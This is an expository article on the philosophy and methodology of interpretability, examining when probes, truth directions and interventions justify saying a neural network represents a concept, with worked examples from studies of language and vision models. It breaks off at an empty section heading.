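# Localisation, functional isomorphism and identity as grounds for saying that a neural network represents a concept

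## What is claimed when a network is said to represent a concept

In research on artificial neural networks, a representation claim is a statement that some internal state of a network stands for a property, an object or a concept. A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training on examples sets the constants in these calculations, so no programmer wrote down what any of them is for. Interpretability is the attempt to find this out after training, and its results are usually representation claims. For example, researchers have reported that language models represent the truth of a statement, refusal and the Golden Gate Bridge.

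The claim that a network represents a concept is rather hard to pin down. Philosophers and neuroscientists met the same difficulty with brains, and they distinguished several relations that might hold between a mental state and a physical one. Localisation means that a particular part of the system carries out a function. Functional isomorphism means that the states of two systems match one to one, in a way that preserves the causal relations among them. Identity means that the mental state and the physical state are the same thing under two descriptions.

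### Layers, activations and directions

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Most current ones are transformers, which process text in a stack of steps called layers. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, informally describes each layer as updating an internal summary of the text so far, in the form of a list of numbers. The list at a given layer for a given input is called the activation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) examined in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. Each position in the text has its own list, and researchers often use the one at the final full stop because the model has processed the whole sentence by then.

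The activation at a given layer is a running total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as the list of numbers the text is converted into when it enters the model, plus the outputs of all the layers up to that point. A statement about "layer 15" is therefore about the total at that layer, and part of that total may have come from layer 3.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, so that it could be plotted on paper, and that a true statement produced (3, 1) and a false one (1, −2). A direction is an arrow on this plot, such as (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The dot product measures how far an activation lies along the arrow. It multiplies the numbers pairwise and adds the results, which gives 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6 for the true statement and 1 × 0.6 + (−2) × 0.8 = −1 for the false one. If true statements generally came out positive and false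 ones negative, a researcher would call (0.6, 0.8) a truth direction. The researcher can also use the arrow to change an activation. Adding it twice to (1, −2) gives (2.2, −0.4), whose dot product with the arrow is +1, and running the remaining layers then shows whether the model treats the false statement as true.

A single number in the list (loosely speaking, a neuron) need not stand for one concept. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a small example with a trivial cause. If two neurons each represent one concept and the whole arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both concepts, but the two concepts' directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. A less trivial reason is that a list of 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, so if a model uses more concepts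 than that, some of their directions must overlap.

A probe is a small model trained to predict some property of the input, such as truth, from a network's activations. The usual kind, a linear probe, learns one direction, takes the dot product of each activation vector with that direction, and converts the result into a probability.

Researchers decompose activations into units called features, which are usually directions. On this view, an activation is roughly a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

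A sparse autoencoder is a second model that researchers train to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large learned set. They don't specify the concepts in advance, and people name the directions after training, typically from the texts on which each one is active.

The standard example of the last method involves the Golden Gate Bridge. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that researchers found a component of a model's activations for the bridge, and that when they strengthened it, the model's output kept returning to the bridge.

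### Vehicle and content, type and token

The word "feature" needs more care than the definition suggests, because researchers use it both for things inside a network and for things in its input. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collected examples from two influential papers. Olah and colleagues wrote in their 2020 paper on circuits that "Features are connected by weights", which places features inside the network. In the same paper, they described a neuron that responds to cats' eyes and the fronts of cars and "not some subtle shared feature", which places features in the image. Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly used the word for things like the colour red or a dog's snout, but occasionally used it for directions in activation space.

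Philosophers separate the two senses as vehicle and content. The vehicle is the internal state or pattern that represents something, and the content is what it represents. On a map, the vehicle is a blue line and the content is a river. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that the two call for different research. Whether a vision model represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things is a question about content, and finding which layer holds the detector will not answer it. Content can also be a whole proposition, such as that Paris is the capital of France, rather than a single property. How a network would build a proposition out of its parts is an open question.

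Authors who use "feature" in the vehicle sense still disagree about how much it includes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature as a subspace (a line, plane or larger flat region through the origin) and leave it to further evidence whether the feature means anything. They also list four things that interpretability researchers call features: single neurons, directions, the learned directions of a sparse autoencoder, and the nodes of a circuit. Barez and colleagues count a structure as a feature only if it both predicts a concept and causally affects the concept's expression. Reporting a feature therefore implies much more about content under their definition than under the first, where it implies almost nothing. It is safer to use "feature" for the vehicle and state the content separately.

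A second distinction, between types and tokens, is independent of this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Types and Tokens* entry gives the example of three Honda Civics, which are three token cars and one type of car. (In machine learning, "token" has an unrelated meaning, a piece of text.) A model that processes the same statement on Monday and again on Tuesday produces two token activations of one type, even if all 4,096 numbers agree. People would ordinarily call the two activations identical. *Identity & identities*, an essay from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, calls this "qualitative" identity, or exact similarity, as opposed to the "numerical" identity that each thing has only with itself.

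The claim that mental states are physical states can mean that every kind of mental state is a kind of physical state (type identity), or only that each particular occurrence of a mental state is some particular physical occurrence (token identity). One can accept token identity and reject type identity. The same choice arises for networks. On one run, a model's representation that Chicago is not in Canada might be a particular state at layer 15, even if no generalisation holds about which states represent this in other runs or other models.

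### One sentence, six claims

The sentence "layer 15 represents whether a statement is true" could express at least six claims about LLaMA-2-13B, an open language model from Meta. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) studied this model on simple statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada". For this model, the paper used the activation at layer 15 over the full stop.

The weakest claim is correlational, that one can predict from the layer-15 activation, better than chance, whether the statement is true. Marks and Tegmark have good evidence for this. Probes that they trained only on comparisons of numbers ("x is larger than y", "x is smaller than y") sorted true from false statements about Spanish vocabulary with over 95% accuracy. They grant, though, that with statements so simple they cannot distinguish being true from being commonly believed. Joshi and colleagues would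 not use the word "represents" on this evidence alone. In their worked example, successful prediction justifies saying that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the model represents refusal there.

A claim about use adds that later layers depend on the state when the model produces its answer. To test this, Marks and Tegmark added a probe's direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model moved towards answering TRUE. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as true ones. They compared two directions derived from the same city statements that classified the Spanish statements about equally well. The direction from a trained probe (logistic regression) scored 0.13, while the direction from the average false activation to the average true one scored 0.77.

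So a direction can predict truth well but have little effect on the model's output, and the reverse also happens. Marks and Tegmark took a direction from text with likely and unlikely endings. It classified truth poorly but scored 0.70 for its effect on the model's output. This may be because the true Spanish statements are nearly always the probable ones (a correlation of 0.95, measured on a larger model of the same family). A direction can therefore push a model towards the word TRUE without having truth as its content.

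The claim also specifies a location. Marks and Tegmark ran the model on a prompt ending with the false statement about Chicago, and replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from a prompt that named Toronto instead, making the statement true. Three clusters of activations affected the answer: one over the city's name, one over the end of the statement and its full stop, and one at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The middle cluster ends at layer 15. This is decent evidence that the representation is over the full stop, but not that it is present at layer 15 and absent at layer 13, since their plots looked much the same for any layer from early-middle to late-middle. Poulis and colleagues also found that the location depends on the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the truth of statements about cities becomes readable in early to middle layers, and the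 truth of arithmetic much later.

Someone might instead mean that the network matches an algorithm. The algorithm might have four steps: look up the city's country, compare it with the country in the statement, store the verdict, and print TRUE or FALSE. On this reading, the layer-15 state has the role of the stored verdict. This claim predicts more than the claim about use. Copying the state from a run on a true statement about Spanish into a run on a false statement about Chicago should make the model answer TRUE, because the verdict's role doesn't depend on the statement's subject. If the state held something more specific, such as a match between a city and a country, copying it should not have this effect. The claim also requires the other steps of the algorithm to have counterparts in the network.

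A fifth reading is that the researcher has found the direction along which the network encodes truth, rather than just a direction that separates the data. The two can differ even when the separation is perfect. For example, if activations again consist of two numbers, a network might encode truth along (1, 0) and an unrelated property, such as formality, along (0.6, 0.8). The best direction for reading off truth is then (1, −0.75), because its dot product with (1, 0) is 1 and with (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so formality cancels out. A probe that finds (1, −0.75) makes no errors, but it has not found (1, 0). Adding (1, −0.75) to an activation to steer the model raises truth by about 1.56 and lowers formality by about 0.94. Marks and Tegmark use this kind of picture to show how logistic regression can miss the direction of interest. The difference between the average activations for true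 and false statements does give the direction (1, 0), provided that formality is equally common in both groups.

Finally, the sentence might assert that the state of representing a statement as true is identical to a state of the network at layer 15. The identity cannot sensibly be between truth itself and a direction, because that would confuse the content of a representation with its vehicle. "Paris is in France" was true before LLaMA-2-13B existed. The token version of the identity claim covers one run of one model, while the type version covers every system that ever represents a statement as true, including models with a different number of layers. The experiments above provide no evidence for or against the type version.

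### The form of the three relations

Localisation attributes an activity A to a part P of a system S, as when we say that the heart pumps blood. The relation is not symmetric, because a part and an activity are different kinds of thing. A part may do several things, and an activity may need help from elsewhere. Saying that the heart pumps blood also does not identify the heart with the pumping, since a stopped heart is still a heart. Barez and colleagues make a related point about refusal: a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing need not be the only representation of refusal in the model, or the whole of it. People in neuroscience have often failed to distinguish localisation from identity. Wright (2026), in *psychoneural identities*, argues from the history of research on reward and motivation that many supposed conjectures about identity are better read as claims about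 localisation or constitution.

An isomorphism between systems A and B is a function *f* that pairs their states one-to-one, leaving none out, so that state *a* leads to state *a*′ in A exactly when *f*(*a*) leads to *f*(*a*′) in B. For example, a traffic light that goes from green to amber to red and back to green is isomorphic to a counter that goes 0, 1, 2, 0. But the shared structure doesn't determine which number corresponds to green. Green can be paired with 0, 1 or 2, and each pairing preserves the structure as long as the other colours follow in order.

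Identity has a stricter logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* entry starts from two principles. Everything is identical with itself (*x* = *x*), and if *x* = *y*, then whatever is true of *x* is true of *y* (Leibniz's law). Symmetry follows because if *x* = *y*, then *y* shares *x*'s property "is identical with *x*", so *y* = *x*. Transitivity follows because if also *y* = *z*, then *z* shares *y*'s property "is something with which *x* is identical", so *x* = *z*.

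Isomorphism is also symmetric and transitive, because one can reverse a mapping and chain two of them together. But only identity obeys Leibniz's law, which says that identical things share all their properties. The traffic light hangs over a road and the counter does not. That difference would refute an identity between them, but it doesn't affect the isomorphism. In the results on truth directions, the logistic-regression direction and the difference-of-averages direction both predict truth, but they cannot both be identical with the model's one truth feature. If they were, they would by symmetry and transitivity be identical with each other and have the same score, but one scores 0.13 where the other scores 0.77.

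Joshi and colleagues do without the stronger relation. They recommend treating what interpretability methods recover as a structure that several different descriptions share, without committing to which hidden entities are really there. This is similar to how twentieth-century mathematicians came to define objects such as groups only up to isomorphism. Whether that is enough depends largely on what the claim is meant to support.

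### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features by the evidence each requires. They use "feature" in the content sense, to mean a property of the input such as "is written in French", and distinguish the feature from its direction. Their six levels, applied to truth at layer 15, are as follows.

- L1, representation. The activation encodes truth statistically: some decoder (any procedure that estimates the property from the activation) beats a predictor that does not use the activation.
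- L2, accessibility. A decoder of a stated kind recovers the property to within a stated error.
- L3, identification. From samples of activations, the researcher recovers the feature directions themselves, up to their order, sign and scale.
- L4, functional substitution. If one replaces the activation with a reconstruction of it, the model behaves as before.
- L5, causal deployment. Removing or strengthening the feature changes behaviour, and does so through the pathway that the researcher claims.
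- L6, mechanistic faithfulness. The account in terms of features predicts what would happen, inside the model and in its output, under changes that nobody used in constructing the account.

The phrase "of a stated kind" in L2 matters because one kind of decoder can recover a property that another recovers poorly. Shi and colleagues consider a layer with a single number. One property adds 1 to it and another subtracts 1, each occurring independently with probability *p*. No linear decoder can account for more than half of the variance in either property, however rare they are. A decoder that also sets negative values to zero accounts for 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of the variance, or about 95% when *p* is 0.05. Anyone who concluded from a linear probe's poor performance on this layer that the properties were absent would be wrong.

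Two of the labels are easy to misread. "Representation" is the lowest level on the scale, although Joshi and colleagues withhold that word on evidence of this kind. "Identification" is a statistical term meaning that the data narrow the candidates down to a class, within which a vector, its negative and the same vector at twice the length all count as one answer. No level on the scale involves a claim that a representation is identical to a network state.

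A higher level does not always imply the ones below it. Shi and colleagues call the levels "evidential commitments" and deny that they form a general chain of logical implications. As one would expect, a lower level can hold without a higher one. The probe that finds (1, −0.75) has L2 without L3, and a substitute that preserves the model's behaviour may compute its results differently, which gives L4 without L6. Evidence for L5 can also be strong where nobody has attempted L4, because a researcher can steer a model along one truth direction without reconstructing everything else in the activation.

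## What a successful probe shows

A successful probe is evidence for the weakest kind of representation claim, the correlational one. Most disputes about probes arise from details of how researchers train and score them.

### Training and scoring a probe

Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, used probes to study how a language model handles incoherent statements. Lee first collected labelled inputs, using 17 cases familiar from philosophy, such as the liar paradox and the square circle. Each case had five statements: the original, three rewordings and a coherent statement on the same subject. One case describes an object that is both entirely red and not red, and its coherent counterpart describes an object that is red on one side only. This made 85 statements, 17 of them coherent.

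Lee then ran Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, on each statement and saved the activations at the last position of the prompt, just before the model began its answer. This gave 35 lists of 2,560 numbers per statement, one from the input embedding and one from each of the 34 layers.

The third step is to train a classifier on these lists. Lee trained a linear probe at each depth. Each probe computes σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where *h* is the activation, *w* is the probe's direction (2,560 weights), *b* is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to fit the labels and does not change the language model.

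Finally, the researcher scores the classifier on inputs that were not used to train it. This is essential here because a classifier with 2,560 weights can fit almost any labelling of 85 examples perfectly. Lee kept each family of five statements together, so that no probe was tested on a rewording of a paradox it had been trained on. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, because a probe that labelled every statement "incoherent" would have an ordinary accuracy of 80%. Balanced accuracy was 0.50, or chance, at the embedding and peaked at 0.79 at layer 18.

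The probe scored 0.79, while classifiers given only the length of the statement, or only its words and letter sequences, scored at most 0.54. Lee also retrained the probe 1,999 times, each time shuffling the labels within each family. Allowing for the 35 depths, the chance of a score as high as 0.79 under shuffled labels was about 0.018. So the probe found something in the activations that correlates with coherence and that simple surface features of the text do not supply.

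### Information and the ability to read it

It is natural to say that the activation carries information about coherence. The standard measure of this is mutual information. The uncertainty, or entropy, of a property *Y* is *H*(*Y*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*), which is 1 bit for a yes-or-no property that holds half the time. The mutual information between *Y* and the activation *h* is the amount by which knowing *h* reduces this uncertainty on average:

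*I*(*Y*; *h*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *h*).

It is zero exactly when the two are statistically independent.

A probe's score gives a lower limit on how much information the activation carries about truth. Suppose half the statements are true and a probe is right about 90% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones. Its answer reduces the uncertainty about whether a statement is true from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the answer carries 0.53 bits about truth. The activation must carry at least as much, since it is the probe's only input. It may carry more, because a better probe might be right more often.

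Mutual information is also insensitive to much of what interpretability researchers care about. A model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot carry more information about the statement than the text does. Transformations that are reversible in principle, such as encryption, leave mutual information unchanged. A layer that holds an encrypted copy of the statement may therefore carry as much information about its truth as a layer that directly encodes whether it is true. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the retina. Its output contains the information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process that output much further before a linear decoder could read the information.

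A linear probe's score therefore measures how well a weighted sum can recover the property after training on a given number of examples, which is narrower than mutual information. This is often what one wants to know, since the calculations inside a network consist largely of weighted sums. But a low score may mean that the information is absent, that a weighted sum cannot recover it, or that the probe had too few training examples.

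### Two features in one number

A linear probe can badly underestimate what a layer stores, as the single-number layer of Shi and colleagues shows. That layer stores *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂, where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are its two features (1 if present, 0 if absent). Suppose each feature is present 10% of the time, independently of the other.

A ReLU decoder can recover *f*₁ by returning *h* when *h* is positive and 0 otherwise. The best linear decoder returns 0.1 + 0.5*h*.

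| *h* | How often | True value of *f*₁ | ReLU decoder | Best linear decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 82% | 0, except when both are present (1% of all cases) | 0 | 0.1 |
| −1 | 9% | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |

The ReLU decoder is wrong only when both features are present and cancel out. This happens 1% of the time with a squared error of 1, so the average squared error is 0.01. The usual score, R², compares this error with the variance of *f*₁, which is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so R² is 1 − 0.01/0.09, or about 0.89. The linear decoder does worse, with an average squared error of 0.045 and an R² of 0.5, because a straight line cannot rise between 0 and 1 while staying flat between −1 and 0.

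The number *h* is the same in both cases, and knowing it removes 0.39 of the 0.47 bits of uncertainty about *f*₁, whichever decoder one uses. An R² of 0.5 from a linear probe therefore doesn't show that half of the feature is missing.

A network might store features in this way because doing so reduces its error. If its one number encoded only *f*₁, and *f*₂ were always decoded as 0, the total error would be 0.1, compared with 0.02 for the shared arrangement with ReLU decoding. There is some evidence of similar effects in real models. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work from 2021 in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences in several languages more accurately than comparable linear probes.

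### Controls on high scores

A powerful probe may learn the task by itself, so the most powerful probe is not necessarily the best one to use. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this that is still in use. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags at random, and labelled every occurrence of the word with that tag. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag.

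Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe did nearly as well on the random tags as on parts of speech, so its high accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second, perhaps because each word's identity is easier to read from the first.

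*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike language, because it gives each word one fixed tag, as if "love" had to be always a noun or always a verb, and the ideal solution is pure memorisation. Attributing success on the control task to the probe alone is also a problem, because an activation that carries a word's identity also carries information about its random tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the use of control tasks for this sort of reason, after its probe scored 74.48% on random tags. That score made it the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests in the paper had indicated the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. The count includes the bits needed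 to specify or train the probe, so memorisation increases it.

Control tasks have spread to new kinds of data. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies them to part-of-speech tags in African languages. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to activations from a model's written reasoning. Its probes predict whether transplanting such an activation will succeed. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. The paper measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5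 7B.

High selectivity does not show that a network learned to encode a property. Barez and colleagues take it to indicate that the activations genuinely encode the property, which is reasonable if "encode" means only that the information can be read from them. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, probed a network that builds molecules from purchasable ingredients and was trained to favour drug-like ones. The probes read the size, polarity and drug-likeness of 32,054 molecules from its activations, while probes with random labels stayed at chance. A S and colleagues then gave the same molecules to a network of the same design with random weights. Its probe scores were within 0.036 of the trained network's on every property. For drug-likeness, R² was 0.581 without training and 0.586 with it.

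Training clearly changed the network, since only the trained network can produce good molecules, but the probes could not detect what changed. The input already specifies the atoms and bonds, and the network's design evidently keeps these properties readable even when its weights are random. A S and colleagues therefore do not treat high probe scores as evidence that the network learned chemistry. They tried only one random initialisation, but the differences are so small that another would be unlikely to change the conclusion.

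*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) gives a general reason to expect such results: if one computes enough random non-linear functions of an input, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth property of it. In the paper's simulation, about 100 random functions were enough to recover two hidden coordinates almost perfectly. The paper also tests DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, on computer-generated scenes. A linear probe recovered the positions of people and animals with an average R² of 0.88, against 0.33 for an untrained copy. Training seems to matter a good deal here, although the untrained copy reached 0.66 when the probe's settings were tuned for it. A control can easily look worse than it should if the probe is not tuned as carefully for it.

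Kutluozen and colleagues also ran the prediction in reverse, from the positions to the activations. If the network mainly encoded where things are, the positions should account for most of the variation in its activations. They accounted for 18%, compared with 2% in the untrained copy. So DINOv3 has learned something about position, but position is a small part of what its activations contain, which the R² of 0.88 does not show.

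### The decoder's dictum

Even a probe that passes all these controls shows only that the information is present and readable, and perhaps that training put it there. Neuroscientists and philosophers have argued about whether information that can be decoded from brain activity is also represented by it. In a typical experiment, a person looks at stripes of one orientation or another while a scanner records a signal from each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue. A linear classifier then learns to tell the orientation from the pattern across voxels. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue against the "decoder's dictum", which they consider false. It holds that if information can be decoded from a pattern of neural activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information.

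On one account, a representation is an internal state that carries information and has a function in the system because of that information. A classifier, however, will use any difference in brain activity between two experimental conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. The primary visual cortex, V1, is a good test case because neuroscientists understand fairly well how its cells encode orientation. Orientation is easy to decode from scans of V1, even though the voxels are too coarse to resolve the columns of cells that encode it. The classifier may be using slight unevenness in how the voxels sample the columns, a bias in V1's map of the visual field, or the edges of the striped image. So even in this favourable case, researchers do not know whether the classifier and the brain use the same information.

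Decoding is misleading in the case of motion. Most cells in the brain area MT+ encode direction of motion and fewer than half of the cells in V1 are sensitive to motion, but classifiers decode motion better from V1.

Part of this argument depends on the limits of brain scanners and does not apply to artificial networks, where researchers have the exact numbers that the next layer receives. The more general worry also applies to artificial networks, because later layers need not use the weighted sum that a probe has found. For example, Marks and Tegmark's logistic-regression direction predicted truth well but had little effect on the model's answers.

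Some defenders of decoding argue that a linear classifier does roughly what a downstream neuron could do, so whatever it finds is at least available to the brain. Ritchie and colleagues answer that we don't know what information the classifier is using, so we can't infer that the brain uses the same information. They also reject the replies that decoding would justify this inference if it were very accurate or predicted the subject's behaviour. In Lee's study, the comparable behaviour is the model's own verdict on each statement. A probe trained to predict that verdict, instead of the correct one, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.92 at layer 17. Lee still calls this result correlational, since a state can predict a decision without contributing to it.

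Another reply is that "representation" has more than one legitimate use. Baker and colleagues distinguish states that carry information, states whose information is useful or in a usable format, and states that the system uses. They count linear decoding as a standard way to study the second kind, and deny that the later notions are more correct than the earlier ones. On this view, a neuroscientist can correctly say that a brain area represents an object's category because a linear decoder can read the category there, provided they don't also claim that the brain uses this information.

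This seems right about the word, but accepting it means conceding most of what the critics wanted. Ritchie and colleagues cite Nikolaus Kriegeskorte as one of the neuroscientists who describe decoding as reading out representational content. Yet Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) tie representation to the function a pattern of activity serves, and Kriegeskorte also co-wrote *Use and usability*. The remaining disagreement is mainly about how often published claims go beyond what the decoding supports.

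### What the probe leaves open about content

The researcher also chooses a probe's label, and other labels might fit just as well. Gessell, Geib and De Brigard, in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, imagine a neuroscientist who trains a classifier to tell from brain scans whether a person is looking at something living or non-living. After she dies and her notes are lost, a colleague finds the scans and the pictures, notices that the pictures show either small or large things, and trains a classifier for size. By coincidence, all the living things were small and all the non-living things were large, so the second classifier sorts the scans exactly as the first did. We can't tell from either classifier's performance whether the brain patterns represent life, size, both or neither.

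The obvious remedy is to show people new pictures, such as elephants and teaspoons. Gessell and colleagues agree that this is the best response in practice, but reply that some further category will always fit the new pictures too. They are right, but the same is true of nearly every scientific hypothesis, and ruling out the most likely alternatives is still progress. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, uses a similar test in its definitions. It calls a property weakly decodable if a probe works on inputs like those in its training set, and strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still works after the researchers change the parts of the input on which the property depends. A probe for a robot's progress through a task might pass the first test by tracking elapsed time, but it would then overestimate the progress of a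 robot that got stuck halfway.

Many concepts in language models overlap in this way. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) tested 1,620 combinations of an arithmetical concept and a place in a model, and found the concept decodable in 1,445 of them (89%). For most pairs of concepts, the parts of activation space that the probes used were more closely aligned than expected by chance, in part because related concepts depend on the same digits. When nearly every concept is decodable from overlapping directions, one probe's success is little evidence of a structure specific to its concept.

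A successful probe also leaves open what format the information is in. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation in which binary codes for numbers were decoded from features of their decimal notation. This showed that the two notations correspond systematically, but it would have been a mistake to infer that the system used decimals. Räz (2023) makes the same point about image classifiers in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*. Where we see an aeroplane, the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Specifying a concept by a set of example pictures doesn't rule this out, although Räz thinks that synthetic images and a combination of methods would help.

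Lee does not conclude that Gemma represents impossibility at layer 18. The category was Lee's own, and it groups statements that go wrong in different ways: a square circle violates definitions, while the ship of Theseus raises a question about identity and is not impossible. The model did not separate these either. Asked to classify the statements, it labelled 58 of the 85 statements paradoxes, including 8 of the 17 coherent ones. It may have only a general signal that a statement resists ordinary reading. The design is also confounded, because every coherent statement was written as a control and every incoherent one was a puzzle or a rewording of one.

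The probe doesn't detect falsehood either. "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is false but coherent, so it would belong with the true statements in Lee's labelling. A truth probe and a coherence probe might agree on a carelessly chosen set of examples in which all the false statements were also absurd.

Other researchers hold that a neuron represents a concept if its activation successfully classifies that concept. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) reports this as a common criterion. The paper's framework, which also covers directions and linear probes, scores each concept on a list by how well it matches the neuron's activity over a set of test inputs, then assigns the neuron the highest-scoring concept. By this standard, Lee's direction would represent incoherence if no other concept on the list scored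 higher.

Yan and colleagues prove limits on the sampling error in such scores. For accuracy, with *n* test images and a list of *k* concepts, all the measured scores lie within √(ln(2*k*/δ)/(2*n*)) of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 concepts and 10,000 images, that is about 2.3 percentage points with 95% confidence. This is useful, but it does not help distinguish "living" from "small". If two concepts coincide on every input that the sampling could produce, their true scores are equal and more data will never separate them. Yan and colleagues warn of a neuron in a chest X-ray model that supposedly represents cloudy lungs but responds to markings from a particular hospital. If the hospital that marks its images also has all the patients with cloudy lungs, the neuron will pass their test.

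### When decodability is enough

Some uses of a probe don't depend on whether the network represents the concept. Ritchie and colleagues mention brain–machine interfaces, which decode neural activity to move a cursor or an artificial limb. The engineers want the device to move as the patient intends, and draw no conclusions about what the brain represents. A monitor that uses a language model's activations to flag conversations about explosives is similar. Its operator needs to know how many such conversations it misses and how many false alarms it raises on realistic traffic, but not whether the model uses the direction that the probe found. If an untrained network worked as well, the operator could use that instead and save the cost of training.

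In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, for example, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) probed a vision model that recognises individual western lowland gorillas in photographs. The probe predicted the animals' sex from the model's activations with an AUROC of 0.91, tested on gorillas new to both the probe and the model. Combining the predictions for all the photographs of each animal raised the AUROC to as much as 0.97. Sex could be predicted about as well before the model had learned to recognise gorillas. This would undermine a claim that the training created the concept, but it doesn't matter to a conservation project that wants to count males and females.

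Researchers on such a project should worry about whether the probe will keep working on new photographs. Nolting and colleagues found that in pictures of females nursing, the probe often relied on the infant, which is little help in identifying a female without one. They found a similar risk in a set of polar bear videos, where two of the zoos had only females and the background alone could reveal the sex. When they tested the probe on a zoo that was not in its training data, it separated the sexes perfectly, but that test included only two bears.

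## What must be added to information before it counts as representation

Almost any state inside a network carries some information about the input, because the network computes it from the input. A person's heart rate carries information about how excited they are, but few people would say it represents their excitement. Many philosophers therefore reserve the word "representation" for states that meet further conditions, and three recent proposals give conditions that researchers can apply to a neural network.

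The truth directions that Marks and Tegmark found at layer 15 of LLaMA-2-13B are a good case for comparing the proposals, because the evidence for them includes interventions as well as probes. The main example is the direction from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. It predicts truth well and scored 0.77 for its effect on the model's answers.

### Three sets of conditions

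In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding says that a pattern of activations represents a property if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and an activation could in principle be wrong about the property for some input. Harding calls these criteria information, use and misrepresentation, and offers them as building blocks that many theories share rather than as a definition.

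On this account, the vehicle is all the activations that one part of a model produces across the inputs of a task. A single activation can't be the vehicle, because a quantity that never varies has no mutual information with anything. It can be said to carry information only relative to some way of decoding the whole pattern. The truth direction is a way of decoding the layer-15 activations, so strictly speaking those activations represent truth, not the direction.

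Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature (information), the system can exploit that information (exploitability), exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature (behaviour), and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behaviour (role). Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, whose information about the streets can be exploited by someone able to navigate with it, but not by someone able only to soak up spilled milk with it. Robust behaviour survives small changes in circumstances, so the map should help from many starting points. The map also carries information about the ink available where it was printed, but it does not represent the ink, because nothing the traveller does depends on that information.

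The two accounts differ in scope. Harding's criteria are relative to a task, so they might show that layer 15 represents truth when the model labels statements TRUE or FALSE. Yetman objects that a representation should help to explain behaviour across every task to which the feature is relevant, as a map does for every journey in the city. Yetman's claims are therefore more useful but harder to establish, since researchers would also have to study other tasks, such as answering ordinary questions.

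In the third proposal, Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels of representation: information (level 1), useful or usable information (level 2), and information that is actually used (level 3). A drawback of the stricter level 3 is that it excludes information that does not yet guide what someone does. For example, someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by its sound, without knowing what it means, has a stored pattern that will matter once they learn the language. At a 2024 conference, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster at which level they thought about representation and at which they published. Some published at a lower level than the one they thought at, and none published at a higher one.

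### Removing and adding a direction

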